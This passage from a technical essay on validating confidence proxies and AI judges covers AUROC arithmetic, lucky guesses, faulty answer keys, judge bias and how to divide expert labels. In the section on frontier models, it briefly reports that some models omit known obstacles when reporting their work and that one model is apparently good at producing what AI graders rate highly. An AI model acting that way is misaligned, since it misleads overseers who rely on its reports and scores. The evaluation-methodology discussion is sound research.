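But the AUROC also shrinks when the questions in a stratum are all about equally hard. For a perfectly calibrated proxy, the size of this effect can be worked out exactly. Take two answers with scores s and t, where s is higher. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is s(1 − t), and the chance of the opposite is t(1 − s). The difference between these is s − t, so the proxy's advantage over chance depends only on how far apart the scores are. Averaging over all pairs gives

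AUROC = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m))

where D is the average gap between the scores of two random answers and m is the accuracy. If scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, D is 0.33 and the AUROC is 0.83. If they are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, D is 0.067 and the AUROC is 0.57. The proxy is equally truthful in both cases, but in the second the questions give it little to distinguish.

An evaluator can compute this value for each stratum and compare it with the observed AUROC. If confidence is well calibrated in a stratum and the two figures agree, a low AUROC reflects the stratum's narrow range. The formula does not apply to miscalibrated scores, so they first need to be rescaled using separate answers. An evaluator can also use a logistic regression slope, which measures how much the log-odds of a correct answer change per unit of score. The slope does not shrink just because the scores vary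 less, although the estimate becomes less precise.

Scores can also be too similar because the proxy is bad. The small open models that gave up to 97% of their answers the top score did so whether the answers were right or wrong. An evaluator can add easier questions to check whether the proxy is bad or the questions were too similar in difficulty. If the scores spread out, the original range of difficulty was too narrow, but if they stay bunched at the top while accuracy changes, the proxy has failed.

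### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test some correct answers are guesses, and a proxy that tracks knowledge can't separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and picks at random among c options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

A = K + (1 − K) / c

Qwen2.5-32B scores 14.8% on MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question. At that accuracy, K, the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing, is 5.3%. The other 9.5 percentage points are lucky guesses, which make up 64% of its correct answers.

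Suppose a signal ranks known answers above guesses with an AUROC of 0.80. Lucky and unlucky guesses have the same scores on average, so the AUROC between them is 0.5. The AUROC for correctness is the weighted average, 0.36 × 0.80 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.61. In general,

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (AUROC for knowledge − 0.5) × K / A

| Test | Options | Accuracy | Guesses among correct answers | An AUROC of 0.80 becomes |
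|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 72.2% | 13% | 0.76 |
| MedXpertQA | 10 | 14.8% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Invented example | 2 | 60% | 67% | 0.60 |

More options don't necessarily mean fewer guesses among the correct answers, because accuracy matters as well.

Guessing can explain part of the drop in AUROC that *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* reports between MedQA and MedXpertQA. The AUROC of 0.781 for predicting correct answers on MedQA corresponds to about 0.82 for predicting whether the model knew the answer. If confidence predicted knowledge equally well on MedXpertQA, its AUROC for correct answers there would be about 0.62. The paper's main result is 0.506, so guessing would account for roughly 60% of the drop. The remaining gap of 0.11 is about three standard errors, which suggests that confidence was also less informative on the specialist questions.

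Correcting for guesses makes the estimate much less certain. Dividing by K / A turns 0.506 into 0.52, but it also raises the standard error from 0.036 to 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.71. The correction also depends on how the model guesses:

- If tempting wrong options reduce its luck to 5%, guesses make up 30% of the correct answers, and 0.80 becomes 0.71.
- If it can always rule out two of the ten options, guesses make up 82%, and 0.80 becomes 0.55.

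Lucky guesses, whatever their share, cannot explain an AUROC below 0.5, because they can pull a higher AUROC down toward 0.5 but not below it. The paper's value of 0.391 for the margin on 200 MedXpertQA questions therefore needs another explanation, such as chance or misleading questions. Correcting for guessing would lower the value to about 0.20, which would make the reversal look stronger.

One remedy is to remove the options and ask for a free-form answer, which is harder to mark. Another is to ask each question twice with the options shuffled and accept an answer only if it is right both times. With 1,000 questions like those in the MedXpertQA example, the model would answer 53 correctly without guessing and about nine more by guessing correctly twice, so guesses would fall from 64% of the accepted answers to 15%. Asking twice is unsuitable for validating agreement between samples, because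 consistency across repeated answers would affect both the proxy and the correctness label.

Whether to make the correction depends on how the system will be used. If it will answer ten-option questions, a lucky correct answer is still correct and 0.61 is the relevant figure. The correction makes sense when the test stands in for open questions, where blind guesses rarely succeed.

### Wrong answer keys

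An error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked right. Let a be the share of answers marked right that are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are correct. With perfect marking, a is 1 and b is 0.

The observed AUROC compares a random answer marked right with a random answer marked wrong. With probability a(1 − b), the first is truly correct and the second truly wrong, as the marks say. With probability b(1 − a), it is the other way round. Otherwise both are correct or both are wrong, and the proxy can do no better than 0.5. If marking errors are unrelated to the proxy's scores, these cases combine to give

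observed AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a − b)

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct and the answer key marks 20% of the correct ones as wrong. All 400 answers marked right are correct, so a is 1. Of the 600 marked wrong, 100 are correct, so b is 0.17. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.75.

| True accuracy | Marking error | a | b | A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
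| 50% | 20% of correct answers marked wrong | 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 5% of correct answers marked wrong | 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 20% of correct answers marked wrong | 1 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 5% of wrong answers marked right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.71 |

The damage from marking errors depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are rarer. A model with 95% accuracy makes so few real mistakes that a 5% marking error accounts for almost half of its apparent ones. For a model with 10% accuracy, rejecting some correct answers does little damage, but accepting a few of its many wrong answers does more.

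#### When key errors reverse the sign

Random marking errors only weaken the relationship between confidence and measured correctness, unless the marks are worse than chance. Errors concentrated on confident correct answers can reverse it. For example, if the answer key is wrong for 60 of 200 questions and a model answers those 60 correctly with high confidence, all 60 answers will be marked wrong.

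| | Answers | With high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, marked right | 40 | 16 |
| Correct, marked wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, marked wrong | 100 | 20 |

When the answers are graded correctly, 76% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones have high confidence, so the AUROC is 0.78. When they are graded by the answer key, the figures are 40% and 50%, and the AUROC is 0.45. An evaluator using the key would conclude that high confidence makes an answer less likely to be correct, when in fact confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones well.

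The example is extreme because the model is confident about every question with a wrong key. But some wrong keys reject answers that a knowledgeable model would give with confidence. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) describes a question from Humanity's Last Exam about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The correct answer is exactly 1, but the key gave "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware introduces small numerical differences.

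### What audits of answer keys have found

#### Humanity's Last Exam

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam removed errors that the public reported through a bounty programme, which ended in March 2025. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of these questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. It adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

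*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit of 321 text-only questions, which used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

The online encyclopedia article on the exam says that the exam's team partly replicated these findings. Scale Labs says that HLE-Rolling, the exam's September 2026 update, had been cleaned up for a year with internal checks and outside experts, and that researchers can move to it once models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling". If 29% of all the answer keys were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 71%.

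Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions affected only the written solution, which plays no part in scoring. The researchers therefore also report results for just the questions where they changed the question or the answer. On these, accuracy and calibration error shifted a lot:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
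|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74 | 45 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell by 35, so most of its apparent overconfidence on these questions came from faulty questions and keys. The models did react slightly to faulty wording, as each model's mean confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the researchers repaired it.

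These results also give a rough estimate of how many questions affected the scores. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the full set and 38 on the corrected questions, which implies that the corrected questions were about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models. That is close to FutureHouse's figure, but both checks used AI systems to help find errors. Experts made the final decisions in *HLE-Verified*, but if the models' answers swayed them, the corrected keys would favour the models.

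#### Physics

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six benchmarks. Of 308 cases, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 were correct answers marked wrong, and only 19 were the model's own mistakes. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

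The physicists reviewed 98 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam on which the model had failed every attempt. They traced 86 of the failures to the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. If the model had actually been right on half of the 90 failures traced to the benchmark or grader, b would be 0.46 among these 98 questions, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.66.

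The model's average score on this part rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions. The physicists' verdicts are the evidence that those questions were faulty. The rise is not separate evidence, because removing any 86 questions on which the model scored zero would have raised its average to about 82%.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, provides a better test because experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with 49 of the 50 questions still in the test.

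Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, had the same problem with 50 new research-level calculations. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but the experts who had supplied the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of 50 right, so most of the answers first marked wrong were correct. An automated check also found two prompts that left a convention unspecified, so the researchers accepted answers that followed from any of the conventions the models had used.

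#### Software

In software tests, a program takes the place of the answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which engineers had already selected from a larger set to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

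- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the task.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the task did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the faults inflate scores, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

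Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro to show that coding agents are overconfident. Their conclusion probably holds despite the audit. Even if 30 of the tasks were broken and every model had solved all 30 but been marked wrong, success rates would rise only to 65% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 52% for Gemini 3 Pro and 57% for Claude Opus 4.5, still below the 73%, 77% and 61% the models predicted. The AUROC values of 0.51 to 0.64 are less reliable, because marking errors could have lowered them.

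#### Whether keys are worse on hard questions

Question writers have more chances to make mistakes on hard questions, and fewer reviewers can catch those mistakes. The audits support this, but their totals are less direct evidence than they appear, because several audits checked only questions that a model had failed, where wrong answer keys are more common than in a random sample.

The physics study allows a rough comparison between benchmarks. Using the same rule to choose which questions to review, the physicists found faulty materials in 86 of 202 questions (43%) from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and in 13, 18 and 26 of 100 questions from three benchmarks based mostly on published exercises and exams. They reviewed 49% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 56% and 74% on two of the other benchmarks, so a more thorough search can't explain why it had a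 higher rate of faults than those two. They reviewed only 22% of the questions on the third and may have missed more faults there.

### Correcting for key errors

Having experts recheck only the confident answers that were marked wrong finds labelling errors efficiently, but it biases the validation in the proxy's favour. Each correction moves a high-scoring answer from the incorrect group to the correct one, so the AUROC can only rise.

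In a fairer check, experts re-mark random samples of both groups without seeing the original mark or the proxy's score. Suppose they sample 100 answers from each group and find that 97 of those marked right and 22 of those marked wrong are truly correct. Then a − b is 0.97 − 0.22 = 0.75, and an observed AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a true value of 0.5 + 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.70.

The formula is valid only if marking errors are unrelated to the scores. The evaluator can also use the re-marked sample to check this. Among truly correct answers, those originally marked wrong should have about the same scores as those originally marked right. If the answers originally marked wrong have much higher scores, the evaluator should calculate the AUROC directly from the new marks, even though the sample is smaller.

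Ambiguous questions need different treatment because their answers have no single true label. One physics problem, for example, did not say which of two standard conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four. The evaluator has to repair or exclude such a question, or accept both answers, and should choose without looking at the proxy's scores.

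## Consequences for evaluating frontier models

Better models make fewer mistakes on easy questions, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes are on hard ones. A proxy that is least reliable on hard questions can therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve, even as the total number of errors falls.

The earlier example of a masked failure had 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Suppose a newer model raises accuracy on the easy questions from 95% to 99% for high-confidence answers and from 70% to 90% for low-confidence answers, while results on the hard questions stay the same.

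| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence errors, easy questions | 35 of 700 | 7 of 700 |
| High-confidence errors, hard questions | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Hard questions' share of high-confidence errors | 58% (48 of 83) | 87% (48 of 55) |
| Accuracy on the whole test | 83% | 90% |
| AUROC, easy questions | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| AUROC, hard questions | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.66 | 0.62 |

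The newer model is safer to trust overall because it makes 28 fewer high-confidence errors. But nearly all its remaining errors are on questions where high confidence suggests the answer is wrong.

For this to be a reason to worry about proxies, four things have to be true:

- Progress removes a larger proportion of easy errors than of hard ones.
- The proxy stays weak on hard questions when the model improves.
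- Evaluators have to rely on the proxy there, because they can't check the answers cheaply.
- Errors on hard questions cost enough to matter next to the easy ones.

The Rasch model supports the claim that easy errors fall faster. If P is the chance of a correct answer and e = 1 − P is the error rate, then

d(log e) / d(ability) = −P

A small gain in ability cuts a question's error rate by a percentage proportional to the model's current success rate on that question. When ability rises from 1 to 2, the error rate on a question of difficulty −2 falls from 4.7% to 1.8%, a drop of 62%. On a question of difficulty 3, it falls from 88% to 73%, a drop of 17%. Hard questions therefore make up a growing share of the errors until the model solves nearly everything.

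Real models show a similar pattern on the E2H-AMC competition problems. In the second-hardest band, GPT-5.4's error rate was 60% lower than the two smaller models', but in the hardest band it was only a third lower. This is only one comparison of three models, so the argument for a general shift depends mostly on the arithmetic.

### Reusing a validity figure from an older model

In the table, the pooled AUROC falls from 0.66 for the older model to 0.62 for the newer one, although confidence works no worse in either stratum. Confidence was a good signal of errors on easy questions, and the newer model makes fewer of them. An evaluator who kept using the older model's figure would overrate confidence as a proxy for the newer model.

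With judge models, even the direction of the error can change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and marked them against a judge model's own answers instead of the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The bias has two parts:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = Pr(both wrong, same answer) − Pr(model right, judge wrong)

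A judge that gets a question wrong gives credit to models that made the same mistake and none to models that answered correctly. On these questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and shares 60% of its joint errors with each of three models.

| Model | True accuracy | Right where the judge is wrong | Same wrong answer as the judge | Judged accuracy |
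|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40 | 96 | 65.6% |
| B | 90% | 120 | 48 | 82.8% |
| C | 92% | 140 | 36 | 81.6% |

An evaluator who had tested the judge on model A would conclude that it overstates accuracy by 5.6 points. Subtracting that from model B's score would give 77.2%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected score. The study therefore recommends checking each model-judge pair against ground truth. However, its judges compared only the chosen options. A judge that reads a worked solution may recognize a right answer it couldn't have found, and would then be less biased against stronger models.

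The reliability of models' reports about their own work can also change between versions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A report that mentions no problems is therefore weaker evidence of finished work when it comes from either of these models than when it comes from GPT-6 Astra.

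### Ranking close models

Model C is two points better than model B but ranks below it. C answers 20 more questions correctly, but the judge gets all 20 wrong and gives C no credit for them. On 12 of the 20, B gave the same wrong answer as the judge and received credit, so C's score is lower. Two strong models both get the easy questions right, so they will probably differ mostly on hard ones. This kind of reversal is therefore most likely when the models are close.

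According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI and three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. Neither index shows how well the models do work that has no answer key. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee.

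A judge could also score one of two closely matched models higher for reasons other than correctness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one user's view and not a measurement, but if it is right, AI graders would overrate Astra in a comparison.

Evaluators can correct a judge's scores with some expert labels, but there is a limit to how many labels the judge can save. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. If a comparison needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge, it needs at least 500 with one. This limit always applies to the best available model, since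 there is no stronger model to judge it.

### Flagging outputs for expert review

Suppose experts review all 240 low-confidence answers from each model in the masked-failure example. They find 86 of the older model's 169 errors (51%) and 46 of the newer model's 101 (46%). They review 2.8 answers per error found for the older model and 5.2 for the newer one.

On the hard questions, reviewing the flagged answers finds fewer errors than reviewing the same number at random. The 40 low-confidence answers contain 26 errors, while 40 hard answers picked at random would contain about 30. Reviewing all 100 hard questions regardless of confidence would find 74 of the newer model's errors with fewer than half as many reviews. But the evaluator would need a way to identify the hard questions that doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

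Another way to save experts' time is to have several judges vote and skip review when they all agree. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people served as ground truth. Judges tended to fail on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

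k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Skipping review on unanimous items would have let through about 29 errors. That is only a tenth of the panel's 280 errors, so unanimity was a useful filter, though much weaker than nine independent votes would have been. Some of the 29 may not be clear mistakes, because the people themselves disagreed on many of the items.

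### Accepting research that nobody has checked

Research and safety work is harder to evaluate because there may be no answer key. Developers who want AI systems to do safety research need a way to tell good proposals from bad ones, and the cheapest would be to use a model as the judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals.

Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,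 which were among the strongest on general tests. General ability therefore does not guarantee good judgement of proposals. But Baig and colleagues estimate that each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark is a poor guide to which models judge best.

Fable 5's accuracy differed greatly between two kinds of pair. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 may therefore have chosen wrongly on most same-prompt pairs because it overvalued how well the proposals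 answered the prompt, but 18 pairs that share some proposals are weak evidence.

The comparison with people has limits. The labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements, and one of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. A quick expert opinion may therefore be a poor check as well.

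Errors of judgement are also easy to miss in otherwise useful work. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for specialist biology and chemistry-related tasks. In each of the two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small changes. A reader who doesn't know the literature would probably think such a proposal was well referenced.

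### Replies to the argument

One objection is that proxies improve along with models, so they don't stay weak on hard questions. Good evidence supports this in some cases. The best Skywork V2 reward model is far better than its 2024 predecessor at preferring a plain correct answer to a more elaborate wrong one, and calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam has fallen.

If the reply is right, the concentration of errors on hard questions is mostly harmless. Suppose the newer model in the table still answers 26 hard questions correctly, but is now highly confident in 20 of those answers and only 20 of the 74 wrong ones. The AUROC on hard questions rises to 0.75, and high-confidence errors fall to 27 in total, 74% of them still on hard questions. Evaluators should therefore worry about the proxy's validity on hard questions, not the share of errors there. The TASTE results suggest that they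 can't assume this validity has improved without measuring it.

Answers to some hard problems are easy to check, so evaluators don't need a proxy for their quality. A computer can verify a formal proof in moments, however long it took to find. Research results can also be easy to check. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each result had a score, so nobody had to judge how promising the experiments looked. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

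This reply works for the problems it covers, which include some of the hardest that models now attempt, but not for deciding whether a safety proposal addresses the right risk. One of the TASTE researchers makes the same distinction and is unsure how well judgement learned on problems with measurable results will transfer to problems without them.

The remaining reply is that errors do move to hard questions but don't matter more there. Easy questions are much more common in ordinary use, so frequent small mistakes could do more harm in total. Whether they do depends on the proportion of hard questions and the harm each error causes. Suppose only 1% of questions are hard, instead of the 10% in the table, and the error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 questions, the older model makes about 38 high-confidence errors on easy questions and 5 on hard ones. An error on a hard question would have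 to be about eight times as harmful as one on an easy question for the total harm from each group to be equal. For the newer model, the counts are about 8 and 5, so it would only have to be 1.6 times as harmful.

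## Validating a proxy within each stratum

To find out whether a proxy works on hard questions, an evaluator has to check some hard answers against ground truth. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the use (ranking models, choosing among answers to one question, or flagging errors) and the lowest validity that would be good enough for it.
2. Fix the strata before looking at any results, with a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the proxy.
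3. Draw answers at random within each stratum and have experts mark them without seeing the proxy's scores.
4. Calculate the validity in each stratum, with an interval.
5. Decide separately for each stratum whether to use the proxy there.

Which statistics to calculate depends on how the proxy will be used. For choosing among answers to one question, Landesberg recommends the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, recovery, and the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best response. Recovery in the Chatbot Arena test was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. Landesberg calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

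The decision to use a proxy in a stratum should depend on the whole confidence interval for its AUROC. Suppose flagging errors requires an AUROC of at least 0.65. The proxy passes in a stratum where the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.84 and fails where it runs from 0.45 to 0.60. If the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.80, the evaluator needs more labels and should not rely on the proxy there in the meantime. Evaluators who test many strata should also use wider intervals. If a proxy were useless in all 20 strata tested, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval lay entirely above 0.5.

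### How many labels a stratum needs

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out the standard error of the AUROC for radiologists who rate scans. With n₊ correct answers, n₋ incorrect ones and a true AUROC of A, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋)

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both outscore a random incorrect one, and Q₂ is the chance that a random correct answer outscores two random incorrect ones. Hanley and McNeil approximated them by Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A), and found that the exact shape of the score distributions made little difference. At A = 0.5, the formula reduces to the one used earlier for MedXpertQA.

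For an 80% chance of showing that a proxy with an AUROC of A is better than chance, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs enough labels that

A − 0.5 ≥ 1.96 × SE(0.5) + 0.84 × SE(A)

| Accuracy in the stratum | Labels to tell 0.7 from 0.5 | Labels to tell 0.6 from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 130 | 520 |
| 50% | 62 | 260 |
| 95% | 300 | 1,300 |

At 15% accuracy, 130 labels contain about 20 correct and 110 incorrect answers, and both standard errors are about 0.07. The right-hand column matters because lucky guesses can lower a good proxy's measured validity to about 0.6 on a hard multiple-choice test.

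The number of correct answers in a random sample is uncertain. A sample of 130 could easily contain only 12, which would raise the standard error to 0.09. To avoid this, the evaluator can label answers in random order until 20 are correct. Stopping when the AUROC looks convincing instead would bias the result.

Several details can make the interval wrong:

- **Ties.** *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) points out that the formula assumes no ties between the two groups, and stated confidence has many. A method by DeLong and colleagues estimates the standard error from the scores themselves.
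- **Small samples.** *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found that DeLong's method gave accurate intervals with about 60 cases in total, if one calculates the interval for log(A / (1 − A)) and converts it back. But at 15% accuracy, 60 labels contain only nine correct answers. In a comparison on 40 sets of molecules, *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that the two methods agreed closely, except on two sets with only eight and sixteen positive cases.
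- **Repeated questions.** Ten answers to each of 13 questions are worth less than answers to 130 different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for grouped data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups made the standard error of a model's score three times as large.

Comparing two AUROCs takes more labels than comparing one with chance. By Hanley and McNeil's figures, showing that a proxy is worse in one stratum (0.825) than in another (0.90) takes 176 correct and 176 incorrect answers in each, or 704 labels in total. Comparing two proxies on the same answers can take fewer, because the proxies share some of their errors. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* that telling 0.80 from 0.90 takes 36 to 142 cases of each kind,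 depending on how strongly the two tests correlate and how fine their scales are. Telling 0.80 from 0.82 takes 909 to 3,709 of each kind.

### Dividing the labels between strata

The best division of labels for measuring overall accuracy is a poor one for validating a proxy. In the masked-failure example, the model was right on 89% of the 900 easy questions and 26% of the 100 hard ones. Suppose an evaluator can afford 200 labels from a large pool with this mix. Overall accuracy is most precise when each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to

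size × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

a rule known as Neyman allocation. This gives 900 × 0.307 = 277 for the easy stratum and 100 × 0.439 = 44 for the hard one, so the hard stratum gets 44 / 321 of the labels, or about 27.

| Division of 200 labels | Easy | Hard | SE of overall accuracy (points) | SE of AUROC, easy | SE of AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 180 | 20 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
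| Best for overall accuracy | 173 | 27 | 2.3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With 27 labels, about seven of them for correct answers, the interval around the hard stratum's AUROC of 0.41 runs from 0.19 to 0.62, so the proxy could be moderately useful or badly misleading. With 100 labels, the interval narrows to 0.30 to 0.52, which rules out a useful proxy. This allocation makes the estimate of overall accuracy half a point less precise.

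By the earlier formula, distinguishing 0.7 from 0.5 takes about 84 labels in the hard stratum and 150 in the easy one. An evaluator with only 200 labels therefore has to decide which stratum matters more.

Neyman allocation also requires each stratum's accuracy, which nobody knows before labelling but which can be estimated from the proxy's confidence. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. It grouped each system's answers into ten bands by an automatic score, and human labels recorded whether the evidence supported each answer. For one system, the scores in the top band were so close to 1 that this allocation cut the band's labels from 25 to five. But the evidence supported only 77% of the answers in that band, and the mean squared error of the system's estimated accuracy rose by 72%. For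 another system, the allocation moved labels away from five bands that each contained only supported or only unsupported answers, and the error fell by half.

The rule helped 13 of the 19 systems, so it is a reasonable way to estimate an average. But it assigns the fewest labels to the strata where a proxy is most confident, and confident errors are the most important ones to find in a validation. Setting a minimum number of labels for every stratum keeps those strata from getting too few.

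### Sharing information between small strata

An evaluator with ten medical specialties and 40 labels in each cannot estimate any one AUROC precisely. A mixed model helps by treating the strata's true values as draws from a common distribution and moving each estimate towards the average:

shared estimate = w × stratum's own estimate + (1 − w) × average of all strata

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between strata. If the strata are alike, τ² is small, each stratum's estimate draws heavily on data from the others, and the estimates become more accurate on average.

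The model can obscure a proxy's failure in a single stratum. Suppose nine strata have an estimated AUROC of 0.75 and the tenth 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.10. The average is 0.715 and the variance of the ten estimates is 0.01225. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that variance, which leaves τ² = 0.00225 and w = 0.18. The tenth stratum's estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.66, so the proxy looks acceptable there. But 0.40 is more than three standard errors below the average, so the failure is probably real.

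An evaluator who uses a mixed model should report each stratum's own estimate next to the shared one, and collect more labels wherever the two differ a lot. Sharing information makes sense only between strata that are likely to be similar, such as several specialties at the same level of difficulty. Sharing it between easy and hard questions assumes that the proxy is similarly valid for both, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

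### Prediction-powered inference

Even a biased proxy can help to measure a model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the proxy over all responses and then adds the average error found in the labelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first sum covers N responses with a proxy score f. The second covers the n responses that also have a correctness label y. Suppose a judge's scores average 0.85 over 10,000 answers. Experts mark 200 random answers and find 76% correct, while the judge's scores for those 200 average 0.84. The estimate is 0.85 + (0.76 − 0.84) = 0.77.

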